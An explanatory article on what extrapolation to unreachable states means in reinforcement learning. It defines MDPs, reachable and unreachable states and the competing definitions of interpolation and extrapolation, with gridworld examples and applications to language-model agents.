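# Extrapolation to Unreachable States in Reinforcement Learning

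## Background: how a reinforcement learning agent gets its training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and network schedulers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) also covers its newer use on language models, where the model may be rewarded for a correct mathematical answer or for code that passes its tests.

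In one established usage, extrapolation in reinforcement learning means performing well in unreachable states, which are states that no behaviour could have produced in the training environment. Suppose a video game always begins with five enemies, and no action adds or removes one. An agent trained on this game never encounters a board with four enemies. If someone later starts the agent on such a board, its behaviour depends entirely on what it learned from other boards. The difficulty comes from how reinforcement learning agents collect their own experience.

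### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, where a state is everything about the situation at one moment that determines what can happen next and what reward follows;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
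- a reward function, which attaches a number to each step;
- a start distribution p(s), the probability that an episode (one run of the task, such as one play of a game) begins in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent does not always receive the state itself. In many video game experiments, it receives the screen's pixels, while the state consists of the positions and conditions of the objects they depict.

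*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) uses a very small MDP that shows all five parts. The world is a 7 by 7 grid with walls only in the outer ring, which leaves 25 free cells. In the diagram, A marks the agent, G the goal, # a wall and a dot an empty cell.

```
# # # # # # #
# G . . . . #
# . . . . . #
# . . . . . #
# . . . A . #
# . . . . . #
# # # # # # #
```

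The agent can move left, down, right or up. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The episode ends when the agent enters the goal cell, which earns it a reward, or after 100 moves. The start and goal cells vary between instances of the game but are never the same cell. Charniak chose to make moves deterministic because random outcomes during training would lead the agent through more states and so make generalisation easier.

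A state in this grid is the pair (agent position, goal position). The walls never change, so the pair can leave them out. The goal has to be in it, because the same move from the same cell earns the reward under one goal and nothing under another. With 25 places for the goal and 24 remaining places for the agent, there are 600 states in which the agent has a move to make. (Strictly, the number of moves already made matters too, because of the limit of 100, but it has no bearing on which move is best.)

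### Policies, returns and values

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In general, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

The return is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

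Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The goal in the diagram is six moves away. If reaching it gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Discounting favours short routes, so an agent that reaches the goal on its twentieth move gets only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14.

Two functions describe how much return to expect. The state value v_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The symbols v\* and q\* denote these values under the best possible policy. In the diagram, q\* is about 0.59 for moving up or left. It is about 0.48 for moving down or right, because the agent loses one move going the wrong way and another coming back. An agent that knew q\* in every state could act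 perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. The agent does not know q\*, so it has to estimate it or find a way to choose actions without it.

### Q-learning and policy gradients

Q-learning estimates q\*. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, which may begin at zero. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it adjusts one estimate:

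Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The update moves the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. Updating one estimate using another in this way is called bootstrapping.

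Suppose all estimates in the grid begin at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps into the goal from a neighbouring cell, the target is 1 and the estimate for that step rises to 0.5. When the agent next enters that neighbouring cell from one cell further out, it receives no reward, but the target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for this earlier step rises to 0.225. Over many episodes, nonzero estimates spread backwards from the goal along the routes the agent has taken.

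Q-learning provably converges to q\* if it keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, the step sizes shrink suitably, and every action in every state keeps receiving updates. To meet the last condition, the agent has to explore. A common scheme is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. After training, the agent usually stops making random moves and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

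Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A function with adjustable weights θ gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. REINFORCE, the policy gradient method in Charniak's experiments, plays out an episode and then, for each move in it, changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

where G is the return that followed the move. The gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. Moves with large returns after them get a large push towards higher probability, and moves with small returns get a small one. REINFORCE uses the returns that actually occurred, so it does not bootstrap. Many later methods, called actor-critic methods, combine a policy of this kind with a learned value function. A policy gradient agent can go on drawing its actions at random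 from the learned probabilities after training, where a Q-learning agent usually takes the single top-scoring action.

Both families share a limit that matters a great deal later: each update concerns a state from the agent's own experience.

### Networks in place of tables

A table for the small grid needs only 600 × 4 = 2,400 entries. A table for a robot with a camera would be impossible to store, since there are more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. In a large problem, nearly all entries would also keep their initial values forever, because an entry changes only when the agent visits its state and tries its action.

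Large problems therefore call for function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of weights, today almost always a neural network, computes the values or action scores from a description of the state. Because all states share the weights, an update made in one state also changes the output in many others. These changes can improve the output in states the agent has never visited, but they can just as easily make it worse.

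Charniak uses a very simple network that takes the 7 by 7 array as input, with each cell holding a code for empty space, agent, goal or wall. The network replaces each code with two learned numbers and multiplies the resulting list by a single matrix of weights to get four outputs, one for each move. Under Q-learning, the outputs are value estimates; under REINFORCE, they are scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The matrix has 49 × 2 × 4 = 392 weights, while the table has 2,400 entries, so the network cannot set the values of all states independently.

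### What decides which states the agent sees

In supervised learning, the training data exist before learning begins. A developer takes a collection of examples with correct answers, such as labeled photographs, holds some out at random, trains the system on the rest, and measures its error on the held-out examples. If the collection comes from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use, this error is a fair estimate of the error to expect. This works because the learner has no influence on which examples are in the collection.

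A reinforcement learning agent has no such collection. As Bista puts the contrast, the agent does not passively receive a fixed dataset, because its actions influence the data it will see later. One equation shows what else has a say. Let η(s) be the average number of times the agent is in state s during an episode. Then

η(s) = p(s) + Σ η(s̄) π(a | s̄) T(s | s̄, a)

where the sum runs over every preceding state s̄ and every action a. The agent can be in s because the episode began there, which is the first term, or because it was in some other state and moved, which is the sum. Three things therefore fix the mix of states in the data: the start distribution p, the policy π and the environment's rules T. The learner controls only the policy, and the policy itself changes as learning goes on. An agent that settles early on one route through a maze soon stops gathering experience of the others.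 An agent that improves at a game gets to later stages that a beginner never sees.

A random split of the collected data is a weaker test of generalization under these conditions. If the agent records 10,000 moves in the small grid with one fixed goal, the record contains at most 96 different moves, because there are only 24 cells to move from and four moves in each. Repeating a move always gives the same outcome, so if 2,000 records are set aside at random, almost every one will have an identical copy among the remaining 8,000. A low error on the 2,000 shows that the network has fitted the record, but it is no evidence about cells the agent never entered or about a goal in another corner. In a larger environment exact copies are rarer, but the held-out records still come from places the agent visited.

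In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued that leaving part of the data out of training tests only how well a model uses data already collected, and ignores the effect of exploration. A policy that performs well on a very small subset of states could pass such a test and be called "general". They added that real applications have so many states that an agent is likely to meet new ones in use, whatever its training contained. They proposed judging the trained agent by its performance in different kinds of state, without reference to the particular episodes it trained on.

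### Contexts and zero-shot testing

For a long time, researchers commonly evaluated a reinforcement learning agent in the same environment where it had trained. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) reviews research that instead trains and tests agents in different environments. Its framework is the contextual MDP, where the context is whatever stays fixed during an episode but can vary between episodes, such as the layout of a level, the position of a goal or the friction of a floor. The full state consists of the context and everything that can change during the episode. The transition function assigns probability zero to any transition that changes the context.

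An experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In a zero-shot test, the agent acts in the test contexts without further training or any data from them. Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from numerical seeds, is a typical case. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, and the experimenters then measure its return over the full range of levels the program can produce. The training levels are a random sample from the test range, much as in supervised learning, but the unit of sampling is a level rather than a single recorded move. In other problems the training and test contexts differ in kind, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real building.

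Kirk and colleagues gave two practical reasons for forbidding further learning. First, learning during deployment often requires too much data or is too risky with current agents. Second, in high-stakes uses, someone may have to verify or audit a policy at considerable expense, and repeat the work after every update. One of their examples is medical treatment, where each patient is a context and every new patient is a zero-shot test.

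In the small grid, the context is the goal position, which stays fixed as the agent moves. There are 25 possible contexts, each with 24 states in which the agent chooses a move. The agent can observe the context because the network's input array includes the goal. Charniak trained agents on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 instances of the game, each with its own pair of start and goal cells, then tested them without further learning on ten instances whose goals did not appear in any training instance.

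## Reachable and unreachable states

Charniak's agents could not have reached any of the test boards during training, because no move changes the goal. Witty and colleagues proposed a general way to distinguish such states from those an agent could reach but doesn't visit.

### Three kinds of state

Their scheme takes an agent that has finished training and has a policy π. It sorts the valid states of the environment by how the agent could come to meet them, with a small positive probability α as the cut-off:

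- On-policy states are those the agent meets with probability greater than α when it follows π from a normal start.
- Off-policy states are those that some policy would meet with probability greater than α, although π does not.
- Unreachable states are all the other valid states. No policy meets them with probability greater than α.

On-policy and off-policy states together make up the reachable states.

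Suppose an agent trains in the 7 by 7 grid with one start and one goal, six moves apart. If its final policy always follows the same shortest route, the six states it passes through before entering the goal are its on-policy states. The agent could also have walked to any of the other 18 free cells, and these are its off-policy states. The 576 states in which the goal is somewhere else are unreachable.

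Whether a state is off-policy depends on the finished policy, not on the training history. An agent that moved at random early in training may have visited all 18 off-policy cells and learned the right move in each. A second agent that trained in the same grid but settled on another route has different on-policy and off-policy states. It has the same 576 unreachable states, because those depend only on the start distribution and the rules of the environment.

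Good performance in off-policy states can therefore come from memory alone. Witty and colleagues described an agent that keeps a table of values and explores until it has visited every reachable state. It would act well in all of them, yet most observers would not say that it generalizes, because it cannot apply what it learned in one state to another. Its table would still hold the initial values for unreachable states. They also separated the two kinds of state for a practical reason. An evaluator of a commercial agent may know the training environment but have no access to the training episodes. The evaluator then cannot tell which off-policy states the agent has visited, but can construct states that it could not have visited.

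A program that treats unvisited and unreachable states alike can also explore poorly. *SUN* (2026) describes a method for choosing an exploring agent's goals. A score based only on how rarely the agent has visited a goal is highest for goals it has never visited, including those it can never reach. The method instead divides the value of heading for a goal by the number of visits to it. If every policy has probability zero of reaching a goal, its value is zero and the agent never picks it.

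### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues defined one capability for each kind of state. Repetition is good performance in on-policy states, interpolation is good performance in off-policy states, and extrapolation is good performance in unreachable states. "Good performance" consists of an accuracy condition and a near-optimality condition. For repetition, both must hold in every on-policy state s:

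accuracy: |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ

near-optimality: v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of its expected return v_π(s), and v\*(s) is the best possible value, as before. The evaluator chooses the small positive tolerances δ and β.

An agent can meet either condition without the other. In the earlier grid example, the best possible return was about 0.59, and an agent that took 20 moves got about 0.14. If that agent predicted 0.14, its prediction was accurate even though its route was far from optimal. An agent that took the shortest route but predicted a return of 0.9 would be optimal but inaccurate.

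Interpolation and extrapolation use action values, and the conditions must hold for every action a in every state of the relevant kind:

accuracy: |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ

near-optimality: q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

With action values, near-optimality alone does not ensure that the agent chooses a good move in s. Since q_π(s, a) takes the first move a as given, the condition only tests how well the agent continues after each possible move. Suppose the goal is up and to the left, and the agent's policy is to move down first and then go straight to the goal by way of the bottom row. Suppose also that it would play perfectly after any other first move. Then q_π equals q\* for all four actions, but the agent gets a return of 0.48 when it could have gotten 0.59.

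The accuracy condition rules out this mistake. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate moves down only if its estimate for "down" is at least as high as its estimate for "up". The true values differ by about 0.11, so at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.056 or more. In general, an agent that meets both conditions and picks the action with the highest estimate falls short of the best possible return from s by less than β + 2δ.

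These definitions assume that the agent produces value estimates, as Witty, Lee and colleagues noted in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the same work. An agent trained with plain REINFORCE has a policy but no value estimates. For such an agent, an evaluator can check only near-optimality, and has to use v\*(s) − v_π(s) so that the measure reflects the agent's own choice of actions.

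The near-optimality condition also requires knowing the best possible return, which is seldom available outside small problems. Witty and colleagues therefore compared the total rewards that different agents earned from the same state, since the best possible return is the same for all of them. This comparison is uninformative when v\*(s) = 0 in a game without negative rewards, because every agent scores zero. Only the value estimate can then show whether an agent has judged the state correctly.

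Both conditions must hold in every state of the relevant kind, so an agent that fails in even one unreachable state does not extrapolate in the strict sense. An experiment that samples some unreachable states and averages the results can refute the claim that an agent extrapolates in this sense, but cannot establish it. Witty and colleagues called repetition the weakest of the three capabilities and noted that much research measures only repetition.

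### Definitions without a threshold

Charniak defined extrapolation as the ability to generalize to "states that could never have occurred at training time". This definition has no α and sets no standard for good performance. The experiments measured the share of test games the agent completed, the number of moves it took beyond the minimum, and the probability it gave to moves that are plainly wrong given the four neighbouring cells, such as walking into a wall.

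*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) formally defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. Equivalently, some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it from a starting state used in training. This is the definition of Witty and colleagues with α set to zero.

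In many small environments, the threshold α makes no difference. With one start state and deterministic transitions, the best policy for reaching a given state reaches it with probability 1 or 0, so every α below 1 gives the same reachable set. If training samples 16 instances of the grid uniformly, a state with a training goal can occur in at least 1/16 of episodes, so every α below 1/16 gives the same set.

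The definitions differ on states that are rare under every policy because of chance. Suppose an event occurs in one episode out of 10,000 whatever the agent does, and α is 0.001. States that can occur only through this event are unreachable under the definition with α and reachable under the one without it. But an agent that trains for a million episodes will encounter the event about 100 times. A state the agent has visited can therefore count as unreachable if the threshold is positive, but not if it is zero (at least in a discrete environment).

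Weltevrede and colleagues showed that, with a threshold of zero, an agent cannot leave the reachable set by acting in the training environment. If some policy reaches s with positive probability, and some actions lead from s to s′ with positive probability, then following the policy to s and taking those actions reaches s′ with positive probability. This argument fails when the threshold α is positive. If the best chance of reaching s is 0.002, and one attempt in ten to get from s to s′ succeeds, the chance of reaching s′ by this route is 0.0002. With α at 0.001, an agent can therefore go from a reachable state to an unreachable one.

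Theorists who study how much data an agent needs also use positive thresholds. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) divides states into "reachable" and "ignorable" ones, with the cut-off at a probability of ε/(SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the loss of return that the designer will tolerate. If each step earns at most 1, a visit to an ignorable state can reduce the return by at most H. A visit could happen in any of S states at any of H steps, so the expected loss from all ignorable states together is at most S × H × ε/(SH²) × H = ε. The agent can therefore neglect these states and still do nearly as well as possible in training. The bound no longer applies if someone later starts the agent in one of these states, because it depends on them staying rare.

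In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) distinguished two settings for tests in new contexts. In reachable generalization, all the starting states in the test are reachable in training. In unreachable generalization, none of them are. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is guaranteed to perform perfectly in the reachable setting, even if it is a memorized table. The researchers conceded that "generalization" may not be the best word for this. In the unreachable setting, the same policy can perform arbitrarily badly.

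Unreachable test cases can come from the same distribution as the training cases, so they are not necessarily out-of-distribution. Weltevrede and colleagues drew training and test contexts at random from the same distribution. If an experimenter picks 16 of the grid's 25 goals at random for training and tests on the other nine, the training and test goals also come from the same distribution, but every test state is still unreachable.

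### Counting the states of the small grid

Each of the 25 possible goals accounts for 24 of the grid's 600 states. There are no inner walls, so the agent can walk from any free cell to any other without crossing the goal, but it cannot move the goal. The number of reachable states is therefore 24 times the number of different goals in training.

| Different training goals | Reachable states | Unreachable states |
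|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 576 |
| 2 | 48 | 552 |
| 4 | 96 | 504 |
| 8 | 192 | 408 |
| 16 | 384 | 216 |
| 25 | 600 | 0 |

Charniak's agents trained on up to 16 instances. Each instance pairs a start with a goal, and two training instances may share a goal, so 384 is the maximum number of reachable states. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, 16 of them contain about 12 different goals on average, which makes about 290 states reachable.

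A second start with the same goal adds no reachable states, since the agent could already walk to the new starting cell. More exploration adds none either, because it can only lead the agent to reachable states it has not yet visited. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about scenes that combine familiar objects in new ways. If the training environment does not contain a combination, neither a more exploratory policy nor more recorded training runs will produce it.

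The count works similarly in Four Rooms, a larger grid that Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) used in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. Doorways connect the rooms, and the contexts differ in the agent's position and direction, the goal, and the doorway locations. The agent can change its position and direction, but not the goal or the doorways, so a test context is reachable exactly when some training context has the same goal and doorways.

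### Unreachable states with and without a way back

An agent cannot leave the reachable set during training, but an agent placed outside it may be able to enter. Witty and colleagues drew a gridworld in which every action moves the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. In the simplified version below, S marks the fixed start, u marks the unreachable cells, and dots mark the other reachable cells.

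```
u u . . . .
u . . . . .
S . . . . .
u . . . . .
u u . . . .
```

No policy can bring the agent from S to the top left corner. If an experimenter puts it there, it can move diagonally down into a reachable cell. From any of the six unreachable cells, the agent is in a reachable cell after at most two moves.

Irreversible actions can also make states unreachable. In an environment from *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent can pick up a sword and a shield but can never put them down. If every training episode starts with the agent holding the sword, all states without the sword are unreachable. An agent placed in one of those states can pick up the sword and continue from a state it could have reached in training.

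In Charniak's grid, the goal stays in the same place for the whole episode, so an agent that starts with a new goal is in unreachable states until the end. Weltevrede and colleagues restricted their analysis to cases like this, where the agent cannot move from unreachable states to reachable ones. One of their examples is a task with a new background colour, which no action can change.

The main experiments of Witty and colleagues include both reachable and unreachable states. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player runs along a network of tracks, scores for each track segment covered for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. They noted that after a modified start, the agent can later reach states it saw in training and use its learned policy there. This is plausible if the experimenter marks a segment as already covered, because the agent could have covered it in an ordinary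 game, and a later board may match an ordinary one. But if the experimenter removes an enemy, the board stays unreachable for the rest of the game because, as Charniak observed, no action in Amidar adds or removes enemies.

A high return is weaker evidence of extrapolation when the agent can move from an unreachable state to reachable ones, because it may need only one or two acceptable moves before its training covers the rest. A low return is more informative in this case, because the agent failed even though only a short part of the episode was new to it. In a closed region, the agent stays in unreachable states for the whole episode.

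### Invalid inputs and the limits of the state space

A neural network accepts many inputs that do not correspond to any state. Charniak's network takes 49 cells as input, each with four possible codes, so it can receive 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) different arrays. Only 600 of them show a board on which the agent has a move to make. The others include arrays with three agents, no goal or a gap in the outer wall.

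Witty and colleagues counted an input as a state only if the transition function is defined for it. This excludes random pixels, which do not show a game position and so have no next position, reward or right action. An agent that reacts oddly to them has therefore not failed to extrapolate.

Under this rule, the evaluator decides how far the transition function extends. An evaluator who claims that an agent generalizes well in Amidar has to define the function for all positions of the player and the enemies. A claim about all Atari games would need a transition function that also covers, for example, the position of the paddle in Breakout. The unreachable set grows as the claim broadens, and its size has no mathematical limit. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can always extend a finite MDP with infinitely many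 states that lead only to themselves and connect to nothing else. All the added states are unreachable, and the process the agent experiences in training stays the same.

Requiring good performance in every unreachable state therefore makes sense only after someone has bounded the state space. In practice, Witty and colleagues also relied on similarity. They studied unreachable states that differ only slightly from on-policy states, and recommended choosing the kind and size of the changes to match the variation expected in use. Neither restriction is part of their formal definition of extrapolation.

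### Changed rules

Suppose someone swaps the effects of "left" and "right" in the small grid. All 600 states stay the same, but the best actions change, so a policy that was perfect in every state now moves away from the goal whenever it tries to approach it sideways. Witty and colleagues classed changes to the transition function as transfer learning, which reuses earlier learning in a different task, rather than as extrapolation. They therefore treated a new movement rule for Amidar's enemies as transfer.

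The classification depends on what the state includes. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) describes a standard way to turn a contextual MDP, a family of environments with different rules, into a single ordinary MDP by adding the context to the state, provided the agent can observe it. In the example, an extra cell in the input could show whether the controls are normal or swapped. There would then be 1,200 states, and the 600 with swapped controls would be unreachable for an agent trained only with normal ones, so the same change of rules would now be a case of extrapolation.

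This only works if the agent can observe the current rule or infer it from what happens. If the swap is invisible, two situations that need opposite actions produce the same input, and no policy that acts on this input alone can be right in both.

### Continuous spaces

The position of a robot arm is a set of real numbers. If its start or its movements involve continuous random variation, any exact position typically has probability zero, just as a person has probability zero of being 1.7 metres tall to infinitely many decimal places. Under both definitions, all such positions would be unreachable, including the ones the arm took during training.

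In a footnote, Weltevrede and colleagues count a state in a continuous space as reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it. Using a positive α also requires a radius r, so that a state is reachable if some policy comes within distance r of it with probability greater than α. Both definitions depend on a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can change which states count as reachable. For example, two positions of a robot arm may be close in joint angles but far apart as camera images.

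The repaired definition determines which states are reachable, but not how hard it is to extrapolate to the others. If a simulated floor always has a friction coefficient of 0.5 during training, a floor with 0.5001 is unreachable, because no action changes the friction and 0.5 is not arbitrarily close to 0.5001. A floor of ice is also unreachable. Only a measure of how much the floors differ, relative to what the task requires, can distinguish the trivial change in friction from the serious one.

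### Agents that act on histories

An agent often cannot observe the full state. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, and several corridors may look alike. Such an agent can act on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. Weltevrede and colleagues suggested that their argument also applies with histories in place of states, but did not formalize this.

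As with states, a history is reachable if some policy could produce it in training. But even a small maze has far more possible histories than states. With four actions, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moves, or about a trillion, so nearly all reachable histories will remain unvisited.

When states are complete histories, an agent also cannot return from an unreachable state to a reachable one. A complete history always includes its first observation, so if that observation could not have occurred in training, every longer history that begins with it is unreachable too, even after the agent enters a familiar corridor. Real agents compress their history into a limited memory and may lose the unfamiliar part after a while. Whether they do depends on the network, so the environment's rules alone no longer determine whether an agent can return to a reachable state.

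### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, described this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. The start distribution is over prompts. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses nearly the same MDP and limits the states to token sequences that begin with a valid prompt.

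Nothing in this process deletes text, so the prompt stays in the state until the end, as the goal does in the small grid. For any continuation of the prompt, there is also a policy that writes it with certainty. If the format keeps the prompt separate from the model's own text, a state is therefore reachable if and only if its prompt is a training prompt, even when the continuation is pages of nonsense. A new prompt that differs from a training prompt by one comma is as unreachable as one in a language the model has never seen, so here too the definition needs a measure of similarity to describe how new a prompt is.

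The threshold α does not narrow down the continuations, because it applies to whichever policy is best at producing them. A useful threshold has to refer to a particular model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax gives every permitted token, and hence every finite permitted completion, a positive probability. Many correct answers are nevertheless so improbable that sampling will practically never find them. The paper therefore calls a question accessible to a model only if the model's probability of answering it correctly exceeds some ε. With n independent attempts and success probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, that is about 2.5% with 256 attempts and 56% with 8,192.

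In one of their comparisons, on hard graph-colouring puzzles, a model trained by reinforcement learning answered 96% of the questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%. For these puzzles, training made correct answers far more frequent, but the original model could already produce them.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used "reachable" in this practical sense in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*. They studied models that search the web, and counted a task as within a model's reach if at least one of K sampled attempts earned the reward. In harder tasks, all 32 attempts failed until the model was given a plan of actions that took it past a certain point. From there, some attempts succeeded without the plan. They called such an obstacle a "reachability barrier". In Witty and colleagues' partition,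 the states behind the barrier are off-policy rather than unreachable, because the model got to them in the same environment with the plan.

Models that use tools also receive text from outside during the episode. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats these models as agents that observe only part of the state and receive tool results and user messages as they act. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, an online shopping task in which the model reads the history and writes a search or a click, and the environment returns the next web page. The model chooses the click but does not control what the shop contains.

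Such a model can start in a familiar history and end up in an unreachable one. The prompt may be identical to a training prompt and the first search may be ordinary, but the search may then return a page that no search in the training environment could have returned. The rule that an agent cannot leave the reachable set applies only within the training environment, and the model is now using a different website, which it could not see at the start. A new date on a page makes the history unreachable just as a completely unfamiliar layout does, so an evaluator still has to judge how much the new page differs from those in training.

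## Other meanings of interpolation and extrapolation

Machine learning researchers also use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in four other common senses that do not depend on which states a policy could have reached. These senses concern the ranges of an environment's parameters, the geometry of the training data, a change in distribution between training and test, and the values of actions missing from a fixed dataset. The same test can be interpolation in one sense and extrapolation in another.

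### Parameter ranges

The physics of many simulated tasks depends on a few parameters, such as the length of a pendulum or the friction of a floor. An experimenter can train an agent with some values of these parameters and test it with others. In this usage, testing with values inside the training range is called interpolation, and testing with values outside it is called extrapolation.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark on this idea from six standard control tasks. In Pendulum, for example, the agent applies a force to keep a pendulum upright, and in Hopper it controls a simulated one-legged robot. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters and comes in three versions:

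- Deterministic (D) uses the default values in every episode. For Pendulum, length and mass are both 1.
- Random (R) draws each parameter afresh for every episode from an interval around its default. For Pendulum, both intervals run from 0.75 to 1.25.
- Extreme (E) draws each parameter from two intervals on either side of the one in R. For Pendulum, these run from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 1.25 to 1.5.

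The diagram shows the three versions of Pendulum. D is the single point in the middle of R.

```
                        length
               0.5-0.75  0.75-1.25  1.25-1.5
     1.25-1.5     E          .          E
mass 0.75-1.25    .          R          .
     0.5-0.75     E          .          E
```

In E, every parameter is outside its R interval, so none of the three versions includes a pendulum of unusual length and ordinary mass.

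Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on each, and named the combinations with two letters. DR, for example, means training on D and testing on R. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent met a fixed goal, such as keeping the pendulum within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps. Three summary figures followed:

- Default is the success rate on DD.
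- Interpolation is the success rate on RR.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of the success rates on DR, DE and RE, or (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

A geometric mean penalises a single bad result heavily. Success rates of 80, 10 and 60 percent have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of about 36 percent. DR counts towards extrapolation even though D lies in the middle of R, because the agent trained with only one value of each parameter. Testing on R therefore measures interpolation for an agent trained on R and extrapolation for an agent trained on D.

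Packer and colleagues mainly compared two widely used algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two methods designed to improve generalisation, and found that the ordinary algorithms generalised better overall. PPO and A2C trained small networks for 15,000 episodes. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78.2 percent of episodes on the default measure, 70.6 percent on interpolation and 48.4 percent on extrapolation. A2C succeeded in 78.1, 76.6 and 63.7 percent. A2C's small drop from default to interpolation is well within the variation between its training runs, but both algorithms did clearly worse on extrapolation.

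Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, A2C scored 100 percent on interpolation and 93.6 on extrapolation. In Hopper, PPO fell from 85.5 percent on the default measure to 39.7 on interpolation and 10.4 on extrapolation. The drops are this large partly because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe small networks from 2018.

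Kirk and colleagues proposed a finer scheme for tasks in which several parameters vary. In their example, some training episodes have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The scheme distinguishes four kinds of test:

- In full interpolation, the combination lies within the training set, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 1.
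- In combinatorial interpolation, each value occurred in training but the two never occurred together, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9.
- In single-factor extrapolation, one value is outside its training range, such as friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5.
- In full extrapolation, every value is outside its range, such as friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

They expected interpolation along an ordered scale to be easiest and extrapolation to a new unordered category, such as a new kind of object, to be hardest. They also saw no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to act correctly with entirely unseen values without another source of knowledge, such as a suitable inductive bias.

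The scheme needs parameters that the experimenter can set. In Procgen, the experimenter can choose only a level's random seed. The level from seed 150 is not between the levels from seeds 100 and 200 in any useful sense, so testing on a new level is neither interpolation nor extrapolation under this scheme.

### Turning contexts into start states

A change of rules can count as a new state if the agent can observe which rules apply, as in the example of swapped controls. Weltevrede and colleagues gave a general argument for this.

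Their argument starts from the condition that the current observation and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The context is fixed before the episode begins and does not change, so every part of it that matters must already be present in the first observation. One can therefore treat the observations as the states of a single ordinary MDP, with one transition function and one reward function. All that the context still does is influence where the episode starts:

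p(s₀) = Σ p(c) p(s₀ | c)

Here the sum runs over the contexts c, p(c) is the probability of context c, and p(s₀ | c) is the probability that an episode in that context begins in state s₀. If training uses n equally likely contexts, p(c) is 1/n for each of them and zero for all others.

In the small grid, the 25 goal positions can be seen as 25 games with different reward functions. Because the agent's input shows the goal, they can also be seen as one game with 600 states, where choosing a goal only restricts which of those states the episode can start in. The state does not need to include any part of the context that has no effect on what follows. In Four Rooms, for example, the context includes the agent's starting cell, but later images do not show it and the agent does not need it.

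The same step turns a new parameter value into a set of unreachable states. Suppose an agent can observe the length of its pendulum and trains only with lengths 0.75, 1 and 1.25. A test length of 0.9 is interpolation in the parameter sense. But no force the agent applies can change the length, so every state with a length of 0.9 is unreachable, as is any state with a length of 5.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes a more recent experiment with this structure, except that the agents could not observe the parameters directly. The agents were trained on simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values. Jeen called a test at 1.0 times interpolation and a test at 2.0 times extrapolation. If mass and damping count as part of the state, every state in both tests is unreachable.

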